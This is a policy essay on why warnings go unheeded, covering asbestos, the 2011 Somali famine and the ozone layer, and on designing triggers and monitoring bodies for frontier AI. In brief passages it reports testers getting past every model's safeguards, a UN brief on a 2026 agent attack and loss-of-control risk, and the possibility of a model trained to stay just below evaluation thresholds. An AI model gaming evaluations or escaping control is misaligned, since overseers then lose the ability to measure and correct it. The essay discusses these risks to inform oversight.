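AISI can advise organisations to improve their security but can't make them do so. People have often put off acting on warnings for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards to workers, the public and the environment. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did or failed to do, and what the results cost. A second volume (2013) added more cases. The table shows the delay for four of the hazards.

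| Hazard | First credible warning | Effective action | Delay | One reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (UK) | 1898, a factory inspector's report | 1999, ban | 101 years | Disease appears 10 to 40 years after exposure |
| Benzene, a solvent (US) | 1897, bone marrow damage in workers | 1987, strict workplace limit | 90 years | Industry challenged an earlier limit in court and won |
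| Lead in petrol (US) | 1925, doctors' warnings at a government conference | 1996, ban for road vehicles | 71 years | Officials left most of the research to the industry |
| DES, a hormone given to pregnant women (US) | 1938, cancers in laboratory animals | 1971, official advice against use in pregnancy | 33 years | The cancers appeared years later, in the women's daughters |

The end dates depend on what counts as effective. Britain had rules on asbestos dust from 1931, but they did little.

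Lucy Deane, the inspector who wrote the 1898 report, described lung injuries in people who worked with asbestos. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. According to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, nobody checked this claim, and the inquiry left asbestos out of its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers probably had no better evidence than the British government, but they would have had to pay the claims.

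In 1930 a government study of 363 workers found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Dust rules followed a year later, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, excluded the builders and insulation workers who used the product, and led to two prosecutions by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, a finding the company's directors had tried to stop him publishing.

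Because the disease developed slowly, each study measured the effect of dust that workers had breathed decades earlier. By then the factories were cleaner, so owners could answer every study by saying that the danger was over, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Murray himself had told the 1906 inquiry that better dust control made the disease less likely. Visitors to a factory also met healthy older and retired employees, but not the people who had fallen ill and left.

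Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate, made for Greenpeace, that a Dutch ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The American ban came later still, 126 years after Deane's warning, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S*, which also describes an industry campaign in the 1990s and 2000s to discredit the researchers.

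In one history in the 2001 volume, the physician John Snow advised the London authorities on 7 September 1854 to take the handle off a water pump that he blamed for a cholera outbreak, and they removed it the next day. Most experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease. But the case differed from asbestos in three ways: people were dying within days of drinking the water, the local authority could act by itself, and a mistake would only have annoyed people who had to fetch water elsewhere.

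The agency chose its 14 main cases because governments had wrongly treated the hazards as harmless. The histories can therefore show how responses fail, but not how often. Measuring that would require a record of all warnings, including false ones. Hansen and Tickner confirmed a few of these among 88 alleged cases. Most of the authors had also worked on the hazard they described. Hindsight also makes the first warnings look clearer than they were. Deane listed asbestos work as one of four dangerous dusty occupations that year, and a minister reading her report could hardly have guessed which one would kill hundreds of thousands of people.

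### The famine in Somalia

An early warning about asbestos was weak, and nobody checked it. In Somalia in 2010 and 2011, two well-equipped monitoring bodies gave repeated and accurate warnings. They were the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and a United Nations (UN) food security unit for Somalia. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from the two bodies in the 11 months before the UN declared a famine.

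| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET forecasts poor rains and severe hunger among herders |
| October 2010 | Deaths begin to rise above the usual level |
| 2 November 2010 | FEWS NET calls for support to protect people's livelihoods |
| February 2011 | FEWS NET warns of an extreme crisis if the April–June rains are poor |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns specifically of famine |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions; donors have given $309 million |
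| 20 August 2011 | Donations have reached $625 million |

The August forecast comes from the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011), the November alert from Global Issues' *East Africa Food Crisis 2011*, and the March warning from FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). Donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the seven months before it.

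*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that the emergency caused 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. The estimate combines some 200 household surveys with a statistical model of what the death rate would have been without the crisis. Two other estimates of that rate, which Checchi and Robinson trust less, give totals as low as 143,000. More than 20,000 people a month died from May to October 2011, so the worst period had begun over two months before the declaration.

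The declaration came late because the criteria for famine are designed to confirm a catastrophe already under way. Under the international scale for hunger, the IPC, an area is in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, over 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. Donors had waited for this confirmation, although leading indicators such as rainfall and food prices had been available for months. In early 2011 aid agencies could still have bought herders' animals before they lost weight and value, giving families money for food.

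### Why donors waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and early-warning bodies. He found that an official who released money for a crisis that never came could expect blame for wasting it. If the crisis came and the money was late, many donors shared the blame. If early aid prevented the crisis, nobody could easily prove that the crisis had been likely.

A small calculation shows how far these incentives can distort a decision. Let F be the personal cost to an official of a false alarm, M the personal cost of acting too late, and p the chance that the crisis is real. The official does better by acting only when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

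p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm would hurt an official's career nine times as much as a late response, the official will wait until the chance of a crisis reaches 90%. For the public, the right threshold is far lower. Bailey quotes estimates for two neighbouring areas hit by the same drought. In Kenya's Wajir district, early action would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia, the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million. By the cost-loss rule, early action pays once the chance of a crisis exceeds 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia. This calculation optimistically assumes that early action removes the need for an emergency response, but it also puts no value on the lives saved.

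Aid agencies also delayed. Their national staff followed the warnings, but people at headquarters made the decisions, and in some agencies it was unclear who those people were. Staff forwarded the warnings by email and felt they had done their part. In Kenya, agencies waited partly because they hoped for better rain. The agencies also kept their joint appeal for Somalia the same size despite the warnings.

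Politics made all this worse. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the areas with the worst hunger, and under American law aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia*, a summary of an article that Bailey co-wrote, reports that funding for the south and centre of the country fell by half between 2008 and 2011 as the United States withdrew support. Agencies thought it politically unrealistic to ask for more. After famine was declared and television showed starving children, the US government relaxed some of its restrictions.

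Money alone would not have prevented the famine. The World Food Programme, the UN's main food aid agency, had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al Shabaab then banned it. But the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and several Islamic charities could still work there, with some restrictions, so donors could have helped earlier through them. In UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013), Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator, acknowledged that the warnings "did not trigger sufficient early action" and that reaching people had been extremely difficult. DFAT's *The Australian response*, an evaluation of Australia's aid, notes that many people consider the delay an unacceptable failure, given how strong the evidence was in early 2011.

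### Money agreed in advance

Bailey proposed settling the argument before the next drought. Donors would agree in advance which reading would trigger funding, how much, and for what. The UN and the Somali government later did this with support from donors and the World Bank. Anticipation Hub (2021) describes their framework, which links hunger forecasts to funds and a list of agreed activities. The framework first released money in June 2020.

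The framework reached its threshold again in February 2021, when experts forecast that 21.5% of Somalis could face a food crisis or worse between April and June, including 3.2% in the more severe "emergency" category. The UN's emergency fund, CERF, provided $20 million to help 661,166 people, or about $30 each. PreventionWeb dates the allocation to April, two months after the forecast. In 2011, donors waited more than four months after the specific famine warning before giving on a large scale. WFP has since set up a similar plan for floods and activated it in October 2023 and April 2024, according to WFP's *Anticipatory action in Somalia* (2025).

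The framework had no trigger specific to drought, and *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, a review of its first use, the release of $15 million in 2020, found that this had led to ambiguity. Locusts, floods or a pandemic can also increase hunger, and each needs a different response, so money released on a measure of hunger alone may fund the wrong activities.

The sums are also small. Twenty million dollars is about 6% of what donors added in the month after the 2011 declaration. In 2022 a record drought brought Somalia close to famine again. WFP says a very large aid effort, which reached 8 million people, averted famine (allAfrica's *Somalia*). The framework may have gained some time, but it did not pay for most of that effort.

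In early 2026 forecasters expected 6.5 million Somalis to face a food crisis or worse, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Food aid in January reached 17% of the 4.8 million people who needed it, according to Anews' *6.5M people in Somalia expected to face acute food insecurity* (2026). In September, as floods worsened the crisis, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) warned of a new risk of famine, and an IPC update in November found that the risk around the town of Baidoa was receding. Pre-agreed finance can speed up the first payment, but it doesn't help much if donors then have no more money to give or choose not to give it.

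### The ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer is the best-known case of governments acting on a warning in time to prevent most of the harm. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They had no measurements of ozone loss. Even so, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1977, several years before most of Europe did.

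In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Their old ground-based instrument had shown low values for several years, but Farman had first wanted to rule out a fault in it. He also wondered why NASA, whose satellite measured ozone over the whole planet, had reported nothing.

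The satellite had recorded the ozone hole, but NASA's software flagged any reading below 180 units as a probable error because nobody had ever measured so little ozone. The software kept the flagged readings, although a popular version of the story says it threw them away. In 1984 NASA's scientists noticed a cluster of them over Antarctica and compared them with data from the ground station at the South Pole, which had wrongly reported normal values because its instrument had been operated incorrectly. The scientists were still investigating when Farman's paper appeared. An automatic check on data quality is sensible, but somebody has to look regularly at what it flags, especially when the flagged readings all come from one place.

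Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research aircraft were still measuring chlorine in the ozone hole and before scientists had settled what caused it. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, which would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. Two provisions allowed members to correct this. Expert panels must assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on substances already in the treaty, by a vote if they can't reach consensus, and the new limits bind everyone without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the change.

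Twenty years later the system had to deal with cheating. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012, although countries reported almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. China had begun inspecting factories and closing illegal ones. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. Nobody could locate the rest of the increase, because few stations were near enough to other possible sources.

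| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (1974) | US ban on most CFC sprays (1977) | 3 years |
| Hypothesis (1974) | Published evidence of the hole (1985) | 11 years |
| Published evidence of the hole (1985) | Montreal Protocol (1987) | 2 years 4 months |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Its entry into force (January 1989) | 15 months |
| Entry into force (1989) | End of nearly all CFC production in rich countries (1996) | 7 years |
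| Rise in illegal emissions (about 2012) | Published detection (2018) | 5 to 6 years |
| Published detection (2018) | Tracing to eastern China (2019) | 1 year |

CFC production ended more than 21 years after the hypothesis, and the Antarctic ozone hole is unlikely to close before the 2060s because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The response was fast only compared with the response to asbestos, but it was fast enough because the danger grew slowly. In the mid-1980s the amount of CFCs in the air was rising by 4 or 5% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 15 years. A quantity that doubled every 4 months would have doubled 39 times in the 13 years between the hypothesis and the treaty.

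Other conditions helped. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the replacements. Members of the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out was costly. The ozone hole was easy to show on a map, and people in rich countries feared getting skin cancer themselves. Anyone with a suitable instrument could measure CFCs in the air without permission from the factories. Detecting the new CFC-11 emissions still took over five years, because old foam and refrigerators also leak the gas and changes in air circulation can mimic a change in emissions. When scientists published the result, governments already had a treaty, a meeting schedule and a ban to enforce, so they didn't have to negotiate a response.

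### What a trigger needs

A trigger is a measurement result, chosen in advance, that obliges someone to take a predetermined action. Suppose a government wants to limit access to AI models that are very good at hacking. It could require the head of the national cybersecurity agency to restrict a model to approved users within 14 days if the model breaks into a standard test network in at least half of its attempts. This rule has four parts, and the earlier cases show what happens when one is missing.

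- The reading is success in half of the attempts. Donors in 2011 had no agreed reading except famine itself. The rule should also name the test, say who runs it and how often, and state what to do if the result is uncertain or the developer refuses to take part.
- The action is restricting the model to approved users. Without a stated action, the agency would have to design and defend one during the crisis. It also needs the legal power and the money beforehand.
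- The person responsible is the head of the agency. In 2011 a warning could pass from inbox to inbox without reaching anyone who had to answer it.
- The deadline is 14 days. NASA's scientists had no date by which they had to explain or report the flagged readings.

Bailey would add a written record of each decision and the reasons for it, including decisions to do nothing. Some agencies kept so little paperwork that nobody could later tell whether anyone had made a decision.

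A trigger agreed in advance also lets the monitoring body sound the alarm later. If prior agreement cuts the response time from 12 months to 2, the alarm level for a danger that doubles every 4 months rises from 12.5% to 71% of the level at which harm begins. The body can then wait ten months longer, and it will have much better evidence by then. A government that prepares its response can therefore expect to act on fewer false alarms and to respond faster to real ones.

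### Fixed rules and discretion

A fixed rule lowers F in the earlier formula, because an official who acts on a false alarm can point to the rule. It raises M, because an official who ignores a true alarm has broken the rule. It also lets other people predict what will happen and prepare for it. These advantages are large when the people in charge have reasons to delay.

But whoever writes a rule has to foresee the situation, and the Somali framework did not provide for the confusion over causes in 2020. A measurement fault or a disputed scoring method can also trigger a rule, as could have happened with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. And a company that knows the threshold can train its model to stay just below it in the test, much as Volkswagen's software kept exhaust emissions within the limit during testing.

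Discretion works better than a rule when something unexpected happens, because a person can consider all the evidence. It works best when that person would suffer from acting late as well as from being wrong. For example, insurers did not need a rule to make them refuse to cover asbestos workers in 1918.

A government can combine the two. It can make the action automatic unless a named person cancels it within a few days and publishes the reasons, so that doing nothing takes effort and leaves a record. It can also match the size of the action to the strength of the evidence. Bailey suggests starting with "no regret" measures that are useful even if the crisis never comes, then releasing larger sums at agreed points as the uncertainty falls. With the Kenyan and Ethiopian figures, the larger sums would follow at a 33% or 13% chance of a crisis, while cheap measures could start well before that.

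The Montreal Protocol fixes the date by which experts must report but leaves governments free to decide what to do about the findings. This arrangement suits a danger that nobody yet understands well enough to name the right threshold for action. It would be too slow for a danger that doubles every few months, unless the reviews took place several times a year.

### Developers' safety thresholds

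AI companies have written triggers of their own. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks describing how they will handle catastrophic risks. Under a typical framework, if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place. If it can't provide them, it should stop developing or releasing the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving any open technical problems.

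Most parts of the frameworks are weak as triggers. Companies describe the risk they will accept with words such as "severe", which can't be checked by measurement, and every company scored below 25% on this point. Many promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now. For major steps such as a pause, most use phrases like "may consider", and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that their framework doesn't list.

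The low scores need careful reading because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and the scoring involved judgement. They assessed what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, an outsider can't hold a company to a promise that is too vague to break. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by making its framework vaguer.

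OpenAI tested its own highest threshold in 2026. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

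The threshold had some effect, since it came with a pause and a restriction on access. OpenAI was also right to act as soon as it could not rule out the danger, because waiting for proof would have used up lead time. But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged whether Astra met it, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough, while it had a product to sell. In this case, the rule left the company with much the same discretion it would have had without one. The release may have been reasonable if the safeguards hold, but an outside body with the power to delay it could have given the public a better reason to believe so.

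### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies mainly on published safety plans and regular risk reports instead.

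Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the most careless ones will set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The argument has some merit. If three companies are equally advanced and one stops for six months, the first dangerous model still arrives on the same date, and the company that stopped has less influence over how the others handle it.

Critics can answer that in a close race no company would have a significant lead, so none would pause, even if every company believed that its next model was dangerous. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies which measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. They also found that some developers had loosened earlier commitments without clear justification. A monitoring body can't rely much on a pledge that a company can delete when it becomes burdensome. A company that stopped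 despite serious harm to its business would give governments a much stronger warning than another risk report would.

Amodei later gave an assurance that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build AI safely. This specifies an action, but not a deadline or a measurement that would trigger it, and the company itself would judge whether it could build AI safely.

Anthropic's argument is stronger against pausing alone than against pausing at all. The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem, because a country that gave up CFCs alone would have lost business to others. They agreed that the treaty would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption. AI developers could similarly promise to pause when a measurement reached an agreed level, on the condition that companies with most of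 the world's frontier computing had joined. They would need someone they all trusted to take the measurement, and a way to tell whether a competitor had really stopped.

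## Choosing who does the monitoring

Companies that agree to pause together need measurements from a body they all trust. A monitoring body's host institution largely determines who funds it, who can close it and what it may see. The table compares four possible hosts for a body that monitors AI. The entries are judgements based mainly on the examples below.

| Home | Access to company data | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Survival |
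|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's office | Mostly by asking | Strong against ministers, weaker against party politics | 1 to 2 years for a full study | Broad, with outside experts for each study | One budget vote can end it |
| Executive agency | Potentially the best, if the law gives it powers | Weak against ministers | Days to months | Deep, if it can pay enough | A new government can close or redirect it |
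| Intergovernmental panel | Almost none | Strong against any single government | About a year, or months for a short brief | Eminent but part-time | Hard to abolish, easy to underfund |
| Private non-profit | By invitation | Strong against governments, weaker against donors and companies | Days to weeks | Deep but narrow | Lasts while donors pay |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the late 1960s, the US Congress had to vote on a supersonic airliner and an anti-missile system while relying on technical advice from the executive branch, which wanted to build both. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice.

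Six senators and six representatives sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with equal numbers from each party, and the chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director and approved each study, usually after a committee had asked for it. Staff then recruited a panel of outside experts and interested parties, such as manufacturers and campaigners, who criticised the drafts but had no veto. The finished report set out several options for Congress without choosing between them.

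In its last years OTA had about 200 staff, including temporary ones, and a budget of about $22 million, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. It published around 750 studies in all, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. One of the most contentious appeared in 1984, a year after President Reagan announced a programme to defend the country against nuclear missiles. In it the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper. After outside reviewers supported the paper, OTA refused, something an office inside the Defense Department could hardly have done.

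The Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Closing OTA let them abolish a whole agency without taking a benefit from any voter. Critics also complained that it was slow and duplicated other agencies' work, and some thought it favored the Democrats, who had controlled the House since it opened. Amo Houghton, a Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the final budget provided only enough money to close the office, which shut in September 1995.

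Congress saved little money by closing OTA. OTA's defenders said that one study, of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers, had saved $368 million, about 17 times OTA's annual budget. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA became neutral because it had to serve committee members from both parties. Neutrality protected it for two decades, but it also meant that neither party had a special reason to save it.

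The complaint that OTA was slow was fairer. Many of its studies took 18 months to two years, which is too long for a danger that doubles every few months. An office like OTA suits questions that change slowly, such as how to regulate a technology once its dangers are known.

For years, Congress had no direct replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tried a technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO's head serves a 15-year term and the agency does much else that Congress needs, so its science team is harder to abolish than OTA was. But the team has no board of legislators from both parties to choose its subjects and defend its conclusions. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding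 it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

### The AI Security Institute

An executive agency can start faster. The British government announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and turned it into AISI that November. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, which is nearly twice OTA's last budget after inflation, even though AISI covers a single technology. AISI can also pay specialists far more than ordinary civil servants earn, which matters because AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

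The UK's AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. It found that AI models completed around half of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but finding a general way round them took several hours with a newer model and minutes with an older one. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the findings describe what models can do in controlled tests and are not a prediction or an assessment of real-world risk. The report also "is not intended to make policy recommendations".

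This restraint lets a company or a foreign government accept AISI's numbers without accepting British policy. It also gives the people who take the measurements less reason to skew them in favour of a policy they have already recommended. However, nobody else has a duty to say what should be done in response to the numbers. AISI does give practical advice on basic security.

Choosing what to measure is also a political decision, and in an executive agency ministers can make it. When the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who disagreed could not appeal to a cross-party board of MPs, because the institute had none.

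AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold one in September 2026. The government describes AISI's relationships with the companies as close and says they have helped to fix weaknesses before release. But a tester that relies on developers for future access has a reason to soften its criticism of their models, even if nobody asks it to.

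The American equivalent shows how quickly an agency's purpose can change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, and his administration set up a US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its mission more on American competitiveness.

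### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

Many governments would distrust findings from another country's agency. An international panel can give them a shared account of the evidence, but it takes longer to set up than a national agency.

UN members agreed in September 2024 that they wanted a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out its rules eleven months later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. None may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must summarise existing research on non-military AI once a year without prescribing policy, and may write shorter briefs in between.

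The Secretary-General proposes the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel, and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people applied. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Britain supported it but urged the members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements, and to publish them.

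Governments cannot edit the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *FAQ* states that its findings need no UN review or approval and that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and governance, but richer countries opposed any channel for influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow and lets governments weaken the wording, but it also makes the result awkward for them to reject later.

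The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026 and plans its next annual report for May 2027. It publishes briefs more quickly, and released one on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio identifies three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found that stopping this attack gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. It released the brief unedited, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

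The panel cannot demand evidence and has no power over policy. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that cannot make rules. The ozone panels, by contrast, report to treaty members who can tighten binding limits. The General Assembly may also reconsider the AI panel's terms at a review in 2027, less than two years after the panel's first meeting.

The International AI Safety Report has no such formal standing and started much sooner. Britain announced it at a summit in November 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it, and an interim version came out six months later. The UN took about 21 months from agreeing on a panel to publishing the panel's first report.

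Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report states that its writers nevertheless had full discretion over the content. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and *Second key update* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) notes the same of the series. Staff from AISI and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

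Bengio founded Mila, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. His involvement may help the two groups avoid repeating each other's work, but it also makes agreement between their reports weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### METR and Epoch AI

Private groups can choose their own questions and publish without a minister's permission. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR depends on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it accepts free access and computing credits. The access is probably worth more to METR than a fee would be because, unlike money, unreleased models are available only from the companies that make them.

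Epoch AI, founded in 2022, mostly uses public information, such as satellite images and published benchmark scores, so a company can't stop its work by withdrawing access. Its main donor has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much research on AI risk. Epoch also does paid work, which caused its most serious conflict of interest.

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Epoch disclosed only after this that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated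 better terms.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap between the two scores does not show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders could not rule out cheating, and benchmarks exist largely so that they don't have to trust the company. A monitoring body should refuse any contract that stops it from naming its funder.

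### What two earlier proposals asked for

Some of this resembles what Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They urged governments to measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation, instead of convening experts whenever something surprised them. Jess Whittlestone later co-wrote the chapter on AI "canaries". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from the industry that governments would be monitoring.

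Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core data, while universities and other contractors did some of the work. The work would also train civil servants to understand the technology and advise other departments. Their model was Gender Shades, a project that found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some combinations of sex and skin type. The American standards agency NIST followed in 2019 with tests of more than a hundred face recognition systems and 1,200 pages of technical results. Whittlestone and Clark proposed turning one-off audits like these into continuous measurement of several areas of AI. A government could then compare the results and notice, for example, that AI for attacking computer networks was improving faster than AI for defending them.

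In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, looked for gaps that the British government was well placed to fill. It wanted companies to disclose standard information, such as details of their computing, and it wanted a central office to deal directly with the developers of general-purpose models. It also proposed a public record of harms and advance notice of large training runs.

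| Proposal | Whose | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| A government team that tests AI systems | Both | AISI and similar institutes in other countries |
| Notice of large training runs | Ada Lovelace Institute | An EU duty to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets a computing threshold, or will clearly do so; the US dropped its version in 2025 |
| A national record of harm caused by AI | Both | Legal duties to report some incidents; public databases run by a non-profit and the OECD |
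| Figures on AI use by industry | Whittlestone and Clark | Regular surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's since 2023 |
| Data on who controls chips, talent and training data | Whittlestone and Clark | Private estimates, including Epoch's |
| Competitions that measure progress | Whittlestone and Clark | Occasional ones, such as a US defence agency's contest for AI that repairs software, 2023 to 2025 |
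| A survey of whom AI datasets leave out, with money to fill the gaps | Whittlestone and Clark | Mostly separate academic projects |

Testing has advanced furthest, while the record of harm is still patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most were better at creating institutions than at evaluation and verification. The study used only public information, and its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which such rules would affect. In July the UN panel called the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

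Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without public monitoring, AI would surprise governments into hurried, badly informed lawmaking. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. This resembles what they predicted, though it was an order and not a new law. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of reckless discretionary intervention. But the United States already had an institute testing models, so having a monitoring body was not enough to prevent it.

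One part of the 2021 plan now looks too modest. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to see more than an ordinary customer could. That level of access would cover face recognition software on sale, but not a model that a developer has used internally for months before releasing it.

### Dependence on the industry

Critics of any monitoring body can object that the companies it watches will come to control it. Companies can do this without bribery, by funding the work, employing the experts, supplying the data or deciding who gets into the building.

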